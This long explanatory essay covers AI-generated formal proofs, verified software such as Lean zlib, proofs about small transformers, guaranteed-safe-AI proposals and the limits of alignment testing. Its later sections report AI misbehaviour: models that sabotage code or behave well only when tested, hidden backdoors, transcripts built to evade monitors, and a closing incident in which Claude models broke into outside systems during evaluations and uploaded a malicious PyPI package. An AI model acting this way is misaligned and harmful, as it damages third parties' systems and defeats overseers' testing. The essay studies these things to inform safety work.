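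Most specialists had been working on the Navier–Stokes equations without an external force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) describes statement C as a loophole that the AI system found and exploited. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but that the most important problem remained unsolved.

The fluid in OpenAI's example starts at rest and would stay at rest without a force. On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't be extended to the unforced case. According to Howlett, the method works only with a very contrived force, unlike anything in nature. Specialists now have to consider that the equations may blow up only under such a force.

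This resembles the trouble with Erdős problem 124, whose listed wording may not have matched what Erdős wanted to ask. Erdős was no longer alive to clarify, but Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved. OpenAI met the official terms and has said it won't claim the prize.

### A written proof and a different Lean proof

OpenAI released its 166-page paper together with Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the code doesn't check the argument in the paper. An AI system that formalizes a written proof uses the prose as a guide and keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, but nothing in this process tests whether the code still follows the prose.

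They demonstrate the problem using the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of it, based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorization is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the polynomial gives 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

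Bastounis and colleagues then describe two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the size of the solution φ and its derivatives up to order m. The paper's bound uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, but the Lean code proves a weaker bound that uses derivatives up to order m + 5.

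Both versions split F into waves with frequencies k, which are pairs of whole numbers, and add up the contributions. In the paper, the contribution of frequency k is at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)³. The number of pairs of size about n is proportional to n, so the total behaves like the sum of n · 1/n³ = 1/n², which is finite. The Lean code uses a fourth power, which makes the terms shrink faster but requires one more derivative. The paper's short argument for its stronger estimate appears sound, so this mismatch does not indicate an error.

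The second mismatch is in a step of the proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical, where the paper and the code bound the same quantity in different ways. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, operations that help to express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The code uses a simpler fact about the same operations, which gives a bound with an extra term that depends on how steeply the difference between the two solutions varies. The AI system may have switched to the simpler fact because it was easier to prove in Lean.

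Neither mismatch casts doubt on the main theorem, because the kernel checked a complete proof of it and the formal statement came from DeepMind's repository. Bastounis and colleagues object to treating the paper as verified, though they agree that the theorem is correct and don't claim that the written proof is wrong. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere can't rely on Lean for the printed version, and a student who works through the 166 pages is studying an argument that no program has checked line by line.

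*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a separate Hindustan Times article about the mismatch, reports OpenAI's response that its models may have found two different proofs. That would explain the mismatch without casting doubt on the theorem, but in offering this explanation OpenAI concedes the critics' main point. OpenAI's code repository describes the code as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper, which is true of the main theorem but not of every lemma. The company could clear up the confusion by listing the Lean statement that corresponds to each numbered lemma and any difference between the two.

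AI systems can help make such a list. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, and it described the discrepancy in just over three minutes. They had told it that they suspected a mistranslation, so this doesn't show how many mismatches it would find unprompted. They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no computer can always solve. That limit applies to any single method meant to work for every possible text, so people can still compare a particular paper with a particular body of code.

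### What the Fermat proof taught

Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem raised none of these doubts about meaning or credit, because Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor, and experts had long understood the argument. The Claude agents followed a well-known 1995 exposition of it.

The achievement was mainly organizational. The Next Web reports that the agents at first lost track of the project and stopped collaborating. They succeeded after Anthropic gave them a platform, Prove2Me, which stores a plain-language description of each theorem statement and maps how the statements depend on one another, so that each agent can see what still needs a proof. Human instructions were as brief as "Push Mazur to be done soon", a reference to a theorem of Barry Mazur's.

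The eleven-day run used about six billion output tokens, which would have cost $300,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Kevin Buzzard had £1 million over five years for his own project. OpenAI's agents used more than 20 times as many tokens as that run to find the Navier–Stokes proof. The two companies used different models, so the token counts only roughly compare formalizing a known proof with discovering a new one.

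To check the 13 million lines for cheating, Buzzard had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned and found only a convenience tactic. But he didn't think he had learned any mathematics. He had put the chance that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%, and he wrote that the formalization "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing". He was impressed that AI agents could formalize thousands of pages of literature from end to end, and he expects that mathematicians will soon formalize new research as they produce it.

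His own project has two aims that Anthropic's code doesn't meet. One is to add the underlying number theory to Mathlib, and the other is to build a document in which people can explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will build such a document. Adding the number theory to Mathlib requires reviewers, and Mathlib already has about 3,000 open contributions and doesn't accept reviews by AI systems.

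### The case for understanding

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a classic argument against relying on formal proofs that computer programs are correct. They held that publishing a proof only starts the process by which a theorem earns trust. Other mathematicians then read the proof, explain it to students, shorten it, generalize it and use the theorem in their own work. Errors come to light along the way, and people come to trust the theorems that survive. Proofs about programs, they argued, would be so long and dull that nobody would discuss them, so they could never earn trust in this way.

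Lean has weakened DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's claim that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. If several independent kernels accept a proof, people have good reason to believe the theorem even if nobody has discussed the proof. But mathematicians also learn from the social process which ideas are important, where else they apply, and which theorems deserve attention, and they can't learn these things from a kernel.

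In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. He cited the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose mostly because people wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about the result.

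He found a more worrying example in his own career. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which fill a space with layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it. His papers were correct but hard to learn from, and people felt that little was left for them to do. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas so that others could join in.

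Critics of the Navier–Stokes paper have the same worry. Gómez-Serrano complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting, but "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". James Maynard of the University of Oxford also found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

Maynard was one of 25 Fields medallists who signed a statement on 11 September criticizing what they called the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. He told NPR that the episode could have shown how well people and AI systems can work together, but he blamed the decisions of the people involved for turning it into a "scrappy, messy battle". OpenAI later announced the advisory group, saying it would help review and share new results but would have no say in how fast the company pursues them.

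Mathematicians had begun this discussion before OpenAI's announcement. Harris wrote in June, in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. In July, Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that the field needed to start asking philosophical questions about its goals (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026).

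One commenter on the blog Computational Complexity asked whether Grigori Perelman, who solved the only other Millennium problem settled so far, had advanced science or just solved the problem. Another replied that he had introduced techniques for controlling Ricci flow (a way of gradually smoothing a curved space) that people had since used elsewhere. By that standard it is too early to judge the Navier–Stokes proof, because someone may yet extract a technique from it.

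### Using a theorem nobody can explain

Number theorists can now use a result even though no one can explain why it is true. For decades they have proved theorems that assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's Lean proof establishes this hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, so every theorem that assumes only that case now holds unconditionally.

One of them concerns a test for prime numbers. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, a simple calculation with a limited set of small numbers will always detect that a number n is composite. Eric Bach later showed that trying the numbers up to 2(ln n)² is enough. For a number with 300 digits, this means about 950,000 calculations. A number theorist can explain why the hypothesis guarantees that the test works, although nobody can yet explain the whole proof of the hypothesis.

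Mathematicians have always relied on theorems whose proofs they haven't read, but they could usually find someone who had. In *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), Stepan Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, compares proofs with software. People already use neural networks to play chess and tell cats from dogs, although nobody can tell from a network's numbers how it does this. Mathematics has one advantage in this comparison, because a proved theorem has no exceptions, while a neural network that has identified a million cats may still fail on the next one.

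### Replies to the critics

One reply is that certainty should come first and understanding can follow. In a post on his Xena Project blog, Buzzard recalls realizing nine years earlier that he no longer trusted many human mathematicians on technical details. If Lean has accepted a proof, people can spend months studying it without worrying that it will turn out to be wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked in this order. They had a Lean-verified proof first. Buckmaster called the original AI-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read", and they were still trying to make it readable when the rumours spread.

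Their experience also shows why the explanation may never be written. In his Computational Complexity post, Lance Fortnow observes that mathematicians now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up properly. If most of the credit goes to whoever claims the theorem first, people have much less reason to write it up.

A group of students at the California Institute of Technology found one way to reward explanation. They had planned a contest called the Mathathon, in which teams would use AI to work on open problems, but thousands of people signed a protest letter. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the students and their critics agreed that teams would look for new proofs of old results instead. They would work for 40 hours, and some teams would then spend two months revising and writing up their work with mentors.

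The students' list includes Walter Feit and John Thompson's proof of a basic fact about groups with an odd number of elements. The proof fills an entire 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. A team led by Georges Gonthier formalized a later version in 2012, so the theorem is no longer in doubt, but people are still looking for a clearer argument.

Another reply is that AI systems can write the explanations too. The OpenAI paper and the pair's Euler paper, both from September, were largely machine-written and hard to read. But both were rushed, and it is reasonable to expect better models to write better. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would have to check that an explanation matches the Lean proof. That check matters if the explanation is meant to document the proof. It matters less to a reader who wants to understand the theorem, because the reader can judge each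 step of a clear and complete argument directly.

Mathematicians can also use software to analyze and revise formal proofs. A program can find every theorem that uses a given lemma, or test whether a condition is necessary by removing it and compiling again. In the Fermat run, the agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems but needed only 29,500 of them, so a program could delete about 800 without affecting the result. People can let AI systems shorten a proof as much as they like, since Lean will report any cut that breaks it. A commenter on John D. Cook's post adds that reviewers can compare two versions of a formal proof directly, without reworking a prose argument each time.

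Shortening a proof doesn't necessarily make it clearer, though. A program can remove an unused lemma from 13 million lines, but somebody still has to notice that a thousand of the remaining lemmas are instances of one idea. AI systems may learn to do this too, but Lean's checks can't be used to reward them for it as they can for correct proofs, because Lean doesn't measure whether an idea helps a person understand.

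### Relying on a result in practice

Someone who only wants to apply a theorem can often do without an explanation. Another commenter on Computational Complexity compares AI proofs to the Risch algorithm, a procedure that computers use to find integrals. The algorithm gives no insight into the answer, but people who just need to calculate are happy to have it. Similarly, a programmer can use Miller's test without knowing anything about the zeta function.

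Users need the exact statement, with all its conditions. A headline about broken fluid equations might alarm an aircraft designer, but statement C only guarantees a blowup under some smooth force, and OpenAI's proof uses a very contrived one. Real fluids also consist of molecules, so the equations are only an approximation at the smallest scales. Quanta Magazine concludes that such results have no immediate practical consequences. A designer needs someone to explain this but doesn't need to read the other 165 pages.

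Understanding a proof becomes important when the real situation doesn't quite match the theorem's conditions. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a control system will keep a machine stable if every sensor reading arrives within 10 milliseconds, and one day a reading takes 12. The theorem no longer applies, but an engineer who knows why it is true may be able to tell whether the system has some slack or will fail at once. The engineer couldn't tell this from knowing only that Lean accepted the proof.

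Proofs that take little effort to produce can replace some of this understanding. The engineer could ask an AI system to prove the theorem again with a limit of 15 milliseconds, and a commenter on Cook's post expects such proofs to make it much easier to keep revising a statement. But someone first has to realize that a reading could be late, and people who understand an argument are more likely to notice which of its assumptions might fail in practice.

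Credit and novelty don't affect whether a theorem holds, so a user can mostly ignore them, but they do affect who will be around to give advice. If the experts in a subject leave, as they left foliations in the 1970s, users will have fewer people to ask whether a formal statement covers their case. After OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians who had spent years on fluid equations explained what statement C leaves open.

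## Safety claims that can be stated as theorems

Lean can check a safety claim only after someone has written it as a formal statement. This is often possible for ordinary software because a program already has an exact meaning. The author writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it.

Until recently, such proofs took far more work than the programs themselves. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives the example of seL4, a verified core for an operating system. Its engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C.

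The same blog post describes an experiment in which language models worked on a decoder for Zstandard, a compression format. The decoder relies on a table that it has to build correctly, and the format's official description supplies three example tables for testing. In about 20 minutes, several models proved that every table the code builds has the right size and never directs the decoder to an entry that doesn't exist. They had to rewrite some of the code to make the proof manageable.

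### The compression library zlib

zlib is a widely used C library that shrinks data and restores it without loss. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization had Claude rewrite it in Lean with minimal guidance. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports that the Lean version passed the library's existing tests and that Claude then proved several theorems about it.

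The main theorem is a round-trip theorem. For any data smaller than 1 GiB (1,073,741,824 bytes) and any compression level, the Lean decompressor succeeds on the Lean compressor's output and returns exactly the original data.

No set of tests could establish this, because there are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte files, too many to try one by one. The theorem covers all of them and every larger file below the limit.

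The limit has no practical purpose. De Moura explains that Claude picked a bound large enough to complete the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. But the limit means that the theorem doesn't cover a 2 GiB backup, for example. De Moura's slides for a March 2026 talk nevertheless describe the code as proved "for every possible input". By June, slides from Lean (2026) showed an improved version in which the caller chooses a maximum output size and the theorem holds for all data up to that size.

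Senjak (2018) had already written a compressor for Deflate, the format at the core of zlib, in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) and proved that decompression reverses it. That work had problems with memory and running time. In 2026, a general-purpose AI model could for the first time produce such a proof almost by itself.

### What the round-trip theorem leaves out

A program can satisfy the round-trip theorem and still be a poor compression library. The theorem doesn't cover:

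- **How much the data shrinks.** A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged also satisfies the theorem, if the decompressor does the same.
- **Speed and memory.** ImperialViolet's Zstandard decoder, also in Lean, is ten times slower than the standard program. Morrison's project included a faster version of the zlib code with a proof that it gives the same results, but this was unfinished when de Moura wrote about it.
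- **Compatibility.** If the compressor and the decompressor misinterpret the zlib format in the same way, the round trip still works, but other programs can't read the files. The evidence against this comes from ordinary tests.
- **Files from elsewhere.** The theorem is about data that the Lean compressor produced. It doesn't determine what happens when someone supplies a damaged or malicious file.
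- **The surrounding code.** The library also opens ZIP archives, and the part that does this has no theorems at all.

Further theorems could cover most of these points, but someone would have to think of them first and know what is achievable. For example, no lossless compressor can shrink every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. A sensible specification might instead require that the output be at most a few bytes longer than the input.

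Leaving a property out of a theorem can be dangerous. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library that passes every test but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker who measures the delays can learn about the key. A theorem that decryption reverses encryption would still hold for this library, and only a separate theorem about timing would expose the fault.

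### Bugs that turned up later

In April 2026 the programmer kirancodes set Claude to attack the Lean version of zlib, as described in the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. kirancodes first deleted all the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude used fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to try to make it fail. They ran the code nearly 106 million times in about 19 hours.

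They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two bugs outside it.

One bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. Numbers in this calculation wrap around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23. The program could then write past the end of that space, a kind of fault attackers use to take over machines. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug. Lean version 4.29.1, released on 14 April, fixed it.

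The other bug was in the unverified code that opens archives. It used the file size given in the archive's header without checking it, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

Both bugs were in places that the proofs didn't cover, and kirancodes concludes that verification works where people apply it. That seems right, although the round-trip theorem doesn't fully explain the clean result. The fuzzers tested for crashes and memory errors, which the theorem doesn't address, and Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, verified or not.

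The original C library shows what can happen without such a theorem. Version 1.4, released on 4 November 2026, fixes at least six faults that could make the main library read or write outside its own memory. *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* (Roelofs and Adler, 2026) lists one that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte space. Claude's theorem is about a different program, so it doesn't protect users of the C library.

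### Connecting the proof to the program people use

Companies have several ways to connect a proof to the software they run. Amazon uses testing for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what, such as which employees can open a file. The theorems are about a Lean model of Cedar, but customers use a separate Rust program. According to de Moura, Amazon compares the two on about 100 million random tests every night and releases no new version unless the model, proofs and tests are up to date. The theorems cover every case in the model, but the evidence that they apply to the Rust program comes from testing.

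Microsoft uses Aeneas, the tool that Breitner used for con-ron, to translate its engineers' own Rust code for the cryptographic library SymCrypt into Lean. The theorems are about the translation, so users have to trust the translator, but no one has to keep a separate model consistent with the code.

Software can fail to protect privacy despite a correct theorem if it doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect published results, and programs achieve it by adding random noise. The standard proofs assumed exact real numbers, but computers round them, and Ilya Mironov used the rounding in an attack that defeated the protection. Jean-Baptiste Tristan's SampCert closes this gap by using whole-number noise and a Lean proof about the program that generates it. Amazon uses SampCert in one of its data services.

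Formal methods are useful for AI safety wherever an AI agent has to act through ordinary software. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents them as a way to oversee AI systems and argues that AI agents have made these methods practical. One of Cedar's theorems is that a rule forbidding an action always overrides any rule permitting it. If every request an agent makes has to pass through Cedar, this holds whatever the agent intends and however capable it is, just as Lean's kernel rejects an invalid proof from any author. But the agent may find a way around Cedar, and someone still has to forbid the right actions.

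### Proving something about a neural network

Restricting what an AI system can do is different from proving how it will behave. A neural network is a program, so in principle one can prove theorems about it. But its behaviour depends on many numbers that it learned in training, which nobody wrote to a specification.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on very small networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. The networks are transformers, the design that language models use, but have only one layer and about 8,300 learned numbers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has about 20 million times as many.

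The theorems give a lower bound on how often the network is right over all possible inputs. To prove such a bound, the researchers first prove that a program, given any network of this design, never returns a figure higher than the network's true accuracy. They then run the program on a particular network, and the figure it returns is the bound.

The simplest such program tries all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and computes the network's exact accuracy. To get a shorter proof, the researchers had to work out how the network finds the largest number, a kind of reverse engineering known as mechanistic interpretability.

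The network gives each of the four numbers a weight, called attention, and mostly copies the number with the most attention. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1, so 50 gets about 41 times as much as 47. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

A proof can use this to skip most inputs. It only has to cover combinations of at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 262,144 of these. Where the explanation of the network is incomplete, the proof assumes that the unexplained part does as much damage as possible, so the bound is lower than the true accuracy.

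Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks and compared 102 ways of proving a bound. Three of them show the trade-off, with averages over all the networks:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Consider three values at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof in the second row is about four million times shorter than the one in the first, and its bound is still good. The third row's proof is shorter still, but its bound is far below the true accuracy. Some other short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, which is too low to be useful.

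### How the proofs grow

The length of the proof that tries every input is proportional to vᵏ⁺¹·k·d, where v is the number of possible values, k is the length of the input and d is the network's internal width. Doubling v makes this proof 32 times longer, and adding a fifth number to the input makes it 80 times longer. The length of the proof that considers three values at a time is proportional to v³·k², so doubling v makes it 8 times longer and adding a fifth number makes it about 1.6 times longer.

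A language model might have 50,000 possible tokens and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts, too many to test. Any proof about such a model would have to rest on an explanation of how it works, and nobody has an explanation of a large model as complete as the one for these tiny networks.

Even a fairly good explanation may not be enough, because small unexplained errors accumulate. Suppose a network contains 100 unexplained parts, each of which can shift the result up or down by 1. If the shifts are random and independent, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 10. But a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless the cancellation can be justified. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key challenge for their approach, and the problem gets worse as networks get deeper.

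A bound on accuracy is also weaker than most people would want from a safety guarantee. An accuracy of at least 95.3% allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and the theorem doesn't identify them. If an attacker can choose the inputs, an average over all of them offers little protection.

Other researchers prove local robustness, which means small changes to a given input don't change the network's answer. For example, an image classifier might provably give the same label to a photograph after any slight change to its pixels. This protects against an attacker, but only near the inputs that someone has checked.

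The networks in this study also had an unusually clear task: "return the largest number" is easy to write as a formula. The method works for any aspect of performance that someone can specify formally, but no one has a formula for whether an answer is honest or whether advice is harmful. De Moura points out that a slow, obviously correct program can serve as the specification for a fast one, but no such program exists for an honest assistant.

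### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Whether an AI system causes harm depends on what happens after it acts, so a theorem about the network alone can't establish that it is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to include the outside world in the theorem. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The plan has three components:

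- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the AI system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, has funded research on this plan through a programme called Safeguarded AI.

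Suppose an AI system controls the outlet valve of a reservoir with walls 10 metres high and measures the water level every hour.

- The world model is that the water rises by at most 0.3 metres an hour when the valve is shut, and doesn't rise when the valve is open.
- The specification is that the water never rises above 10 metres.
- The proof relies on a rule that the valve opens for the next hour whenever the reading is 9.5 metres or more. After a reading below 9.5, the water can't rise past 9.8 before the next reading. After a higher reading, the valve is open and the water doesn't rise. So if the level starts below 9.5 metres, it never goes above 9.8.

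Lean could check this proof in a moment, and nobody has to understand the AI system to write it. A few lines of ordinary code can open the valve at 9.5 metres whatever the AI system outputs, and the proof depends only on that code. This avoids the difficulty of proving anything about a large network. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this, since their guarantee applies to the AI system together with the hardware and software around it.

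The guarantee can still fail in practice, even though the proof remains valid. A storm may raise the water by 0.7 metres in an hour, from 9.4 to 10.1. The valve may jam, or the sensor may give a wrong reading. The controller may also meet its specification and flood a village downstream, because nobody included the village in the specification.

In their proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept as a guarantee a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on that limit as computing time increases. Anyone relying on such an estimate needs to know how close it is to the limit, which a proof checker can't determine.

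### Why its supporters don't rely on testing

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. In principle, a developer could also hide a backdoor that testers can't find without knowing its trigger. A model that recognizes when it is being tested could behave well only during the tests.

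Ruling out rare failures also takes a very large number of tests. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average still has a 37% chance of completing the first million without a failure. Reaching the usual 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles, and the result would apply only as long as driving conditions stayed the same.

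Bridge building is one example of what theory can achieve. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. With a better understanding of structures, engineers brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers don't have a perfect model of the world either, so a model doesn't have to be exact to be useful. But the comparison is limited, because engineers could correct their models after each collapse, and the laws that govern steel didn't change in response to the bridges.

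### The argument over the world model

Andrew Dickson makes the main case against the proposal in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and that biology, chemistry and much of physics have no such rules for the situations that matter. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about starting conditions, which are very hard to measure. He therefore doubts that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

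Dickson's objection is about whether the theorem describes the world, so it would apply even if the proof checker never accepted an invalid proof.

The probability of harm is at most the probability that the world model is wrong plus the probability of harm if the model is right. Suppose a proof limits the risk to one in a million if the model is right, and engineers are 99% sure of the model. The overall limit is then about 1%, ten thousand times higher than the figure in the theorem. A stronger proof would barely lower this limit, so engineers would need more confidence in the model to reduce it much.

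Dalrymple and colleagues' paper already contains several replies to this kind of objection. One is to make the model pessimistic. The reservoir's engineers could assume that the water may rise by 2 metres an hour, far faster than in any recorded storm, and open the valve at 8 metres. The theorem then holds in much worse weather, but the reservoir stores less water.

Pessimism works well for the reservoir because the engineers need to worry about only one quantity and know which direction is dangerous. It is much harder to apply to an AI system that writes emails. A model that allows for every way a reader might react can't rule out harm from any message, so only a system that sends nothing would be provably safe.

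Another reply is to use many world models, each with a probability, instead of trusting one. This helps when the engineers are unsure about a number, such as the heaviest possible rainfall, but not when all the models leave out the same possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover all future effects relevant to the specification, which is the most demanding part of their definition. They acknowledge that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so the model has to cover a world that the AI system is changing.

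Researchers have also suggested that AI systems learn their world models from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that can be formally analysed, with a measured error between the detailed model and the simplified one used in proofs. The agent would keep checking its predictions against what happens and correct the model when they differ. The approach is still a research programme, although the paper points to early results for several of its parts.

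A learned model may predict well on average and still be unsafe to rely on. In the reservoir, for example, a model could be right on 9,999 days and wrong on the day of the storm. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone isn't evidence of safety. Errors can enter through the system's sensors, memory, predictions, choice of plan or execution of the plan, and later updates can make them permanent.

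### The argument over the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a specification that forbids an AI system from taking any action that may plausibly cause harm to a person. Stating this as a theorem requires mathematical definitions of "harm" and "cause". They cite proposals for both, some by their co-author Joseph Halpern, but admit that neither is easy to formalize in general.

A specification of harm can go wrong in the same ways as a formal statement in mathematics, but people are less likely to notice. Reviewers can test a definition of density on the even numbers because they know the right answer. People disagree about whether a frightening but accurate medical diagnosis harms the patient, so reviewers have no agreed answer to test a definition of harm against.

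Dalrymple and colleagues respond that the specification should reflect society's view of acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and that developers could use several specifications at once. De Moura notes that a specification for a medical device or an AI safety monitor contains value judgements. Writing the specification formally doesn't settle those judgements, but people can at least read it and object to it.

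The approach is most promising where people already agree on what counts as failure and have measured the surroundings well. In the case of the reservoir, everyone agrees that it shouldn't overflow, and engineers have rainfall records. They can also compare the water level with the model's predictions every hour and take over if the two diverge. That safeguard works only if errors show up while there is still time to act. If an AI system's first serious mistake could be irreversible, the world model has to be right before the system is used.

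## Alignment research that no proof checker can judge

Most alignment research doesn't aim to prove theorems. Researchers train models and test how they behave, study what happens inside them, predict what future models will do, and argue about which problems matter. Lean can check any mathematics in this work, but not the main conclusions.

Experiments on trained models are the most familiar kind of alignment research that a proof checker can't judge. In mid-2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which AI models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud or misbehaved in other ways. It also published a set of test transcripts designed to get past AI monitors. Other researchers can repeat work like this if they have access to the models.

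Researchers also look inside models to explain their behaviour. Gross and colleagues turned their explanation of a tiny network into a proof about its accuracy. Explanations of large models are too incomplete for that, so researchers treat them as hypotheses and test them, for example by altering part of the network and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

Forecasts are harder to test in time. Someone who predicts that a more capable model will hide its intentions can't test the prediction until that model exists.

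Some claims can't be tested directly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is about how people could check alignment research done by AI systems. He argues that building an AI system that does this research as well as the best human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people should attempt that first. This is plausible, but readers can only judge it by thinking it through.

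### One claim and four questions

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a claim similar to "this training method removes deceptive behaviour from this model". They had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. An auditor could ask the same four questions about such a claim as about a Lean proof, but each answer would be less definite.

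The first question is whether the statement is the right one. Chen and colleagues count a model as deceptive if, under pressure, it states something it "knows" to be false. A tester can estimate what the model knows by asking the same question without pressure and comparing the answers. Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's chatbot whether a car has been in an accident. The chatbot has the repair records but replies only that the car passed its inspection last month. The reply is true, so it isn't deception under this definition, though the buyer would probably consider it deceptive. Chen and colleagues also treat lying on instruction as a separate mechanism that the same training might not affect.

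Every experiment needs some definition, and this one's is reasonable, but researchers have no agreed definition to compare it with. Nobody has a vetted statement of "the model is not deceptive" comparable to the one in Mathlib that auditors of the Riemann Hypothesis proof could use.

For a Lean proof, the second question is whether the code compiles. The nearest equivalent for an experiment is whether someone else can rerun it. Chen and colleagues make this possible by publishing their code and using models that anyone can download. Volunteers who compiled the Riemann Hypothesis proof all got exactly the same export, but a second training run usually produces a slightly different model with a slightly different score, so researchers have to decide how large a difference to accept. If a company hasn't released its model, outsiders can't repeat the training at all.

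The third question is whether the evidence establishes the claim. The benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases, in Chen and colleagues' study have about 200 examples each on average. Even a perfect score only puts an upper limit on a model's likely failure rate. If a model passed all 200 examples in a deception test, that limit would be about 1.5% at 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 15,000 deceptive conversations in a million similar ones.

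Further training could also undo the improvement. In its summary of the study, Anthropic notes that the researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### When the model may know about the test

The last thing to check about a Lean proof is whether it exploits a flaw in the checker. The proof doesn't change when it is checked. In an alignment experiment, however, the checker is a set of tests, and the model may behave differently if it recognizes them.

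Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how hard it is to interpret behaviour under testing. Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

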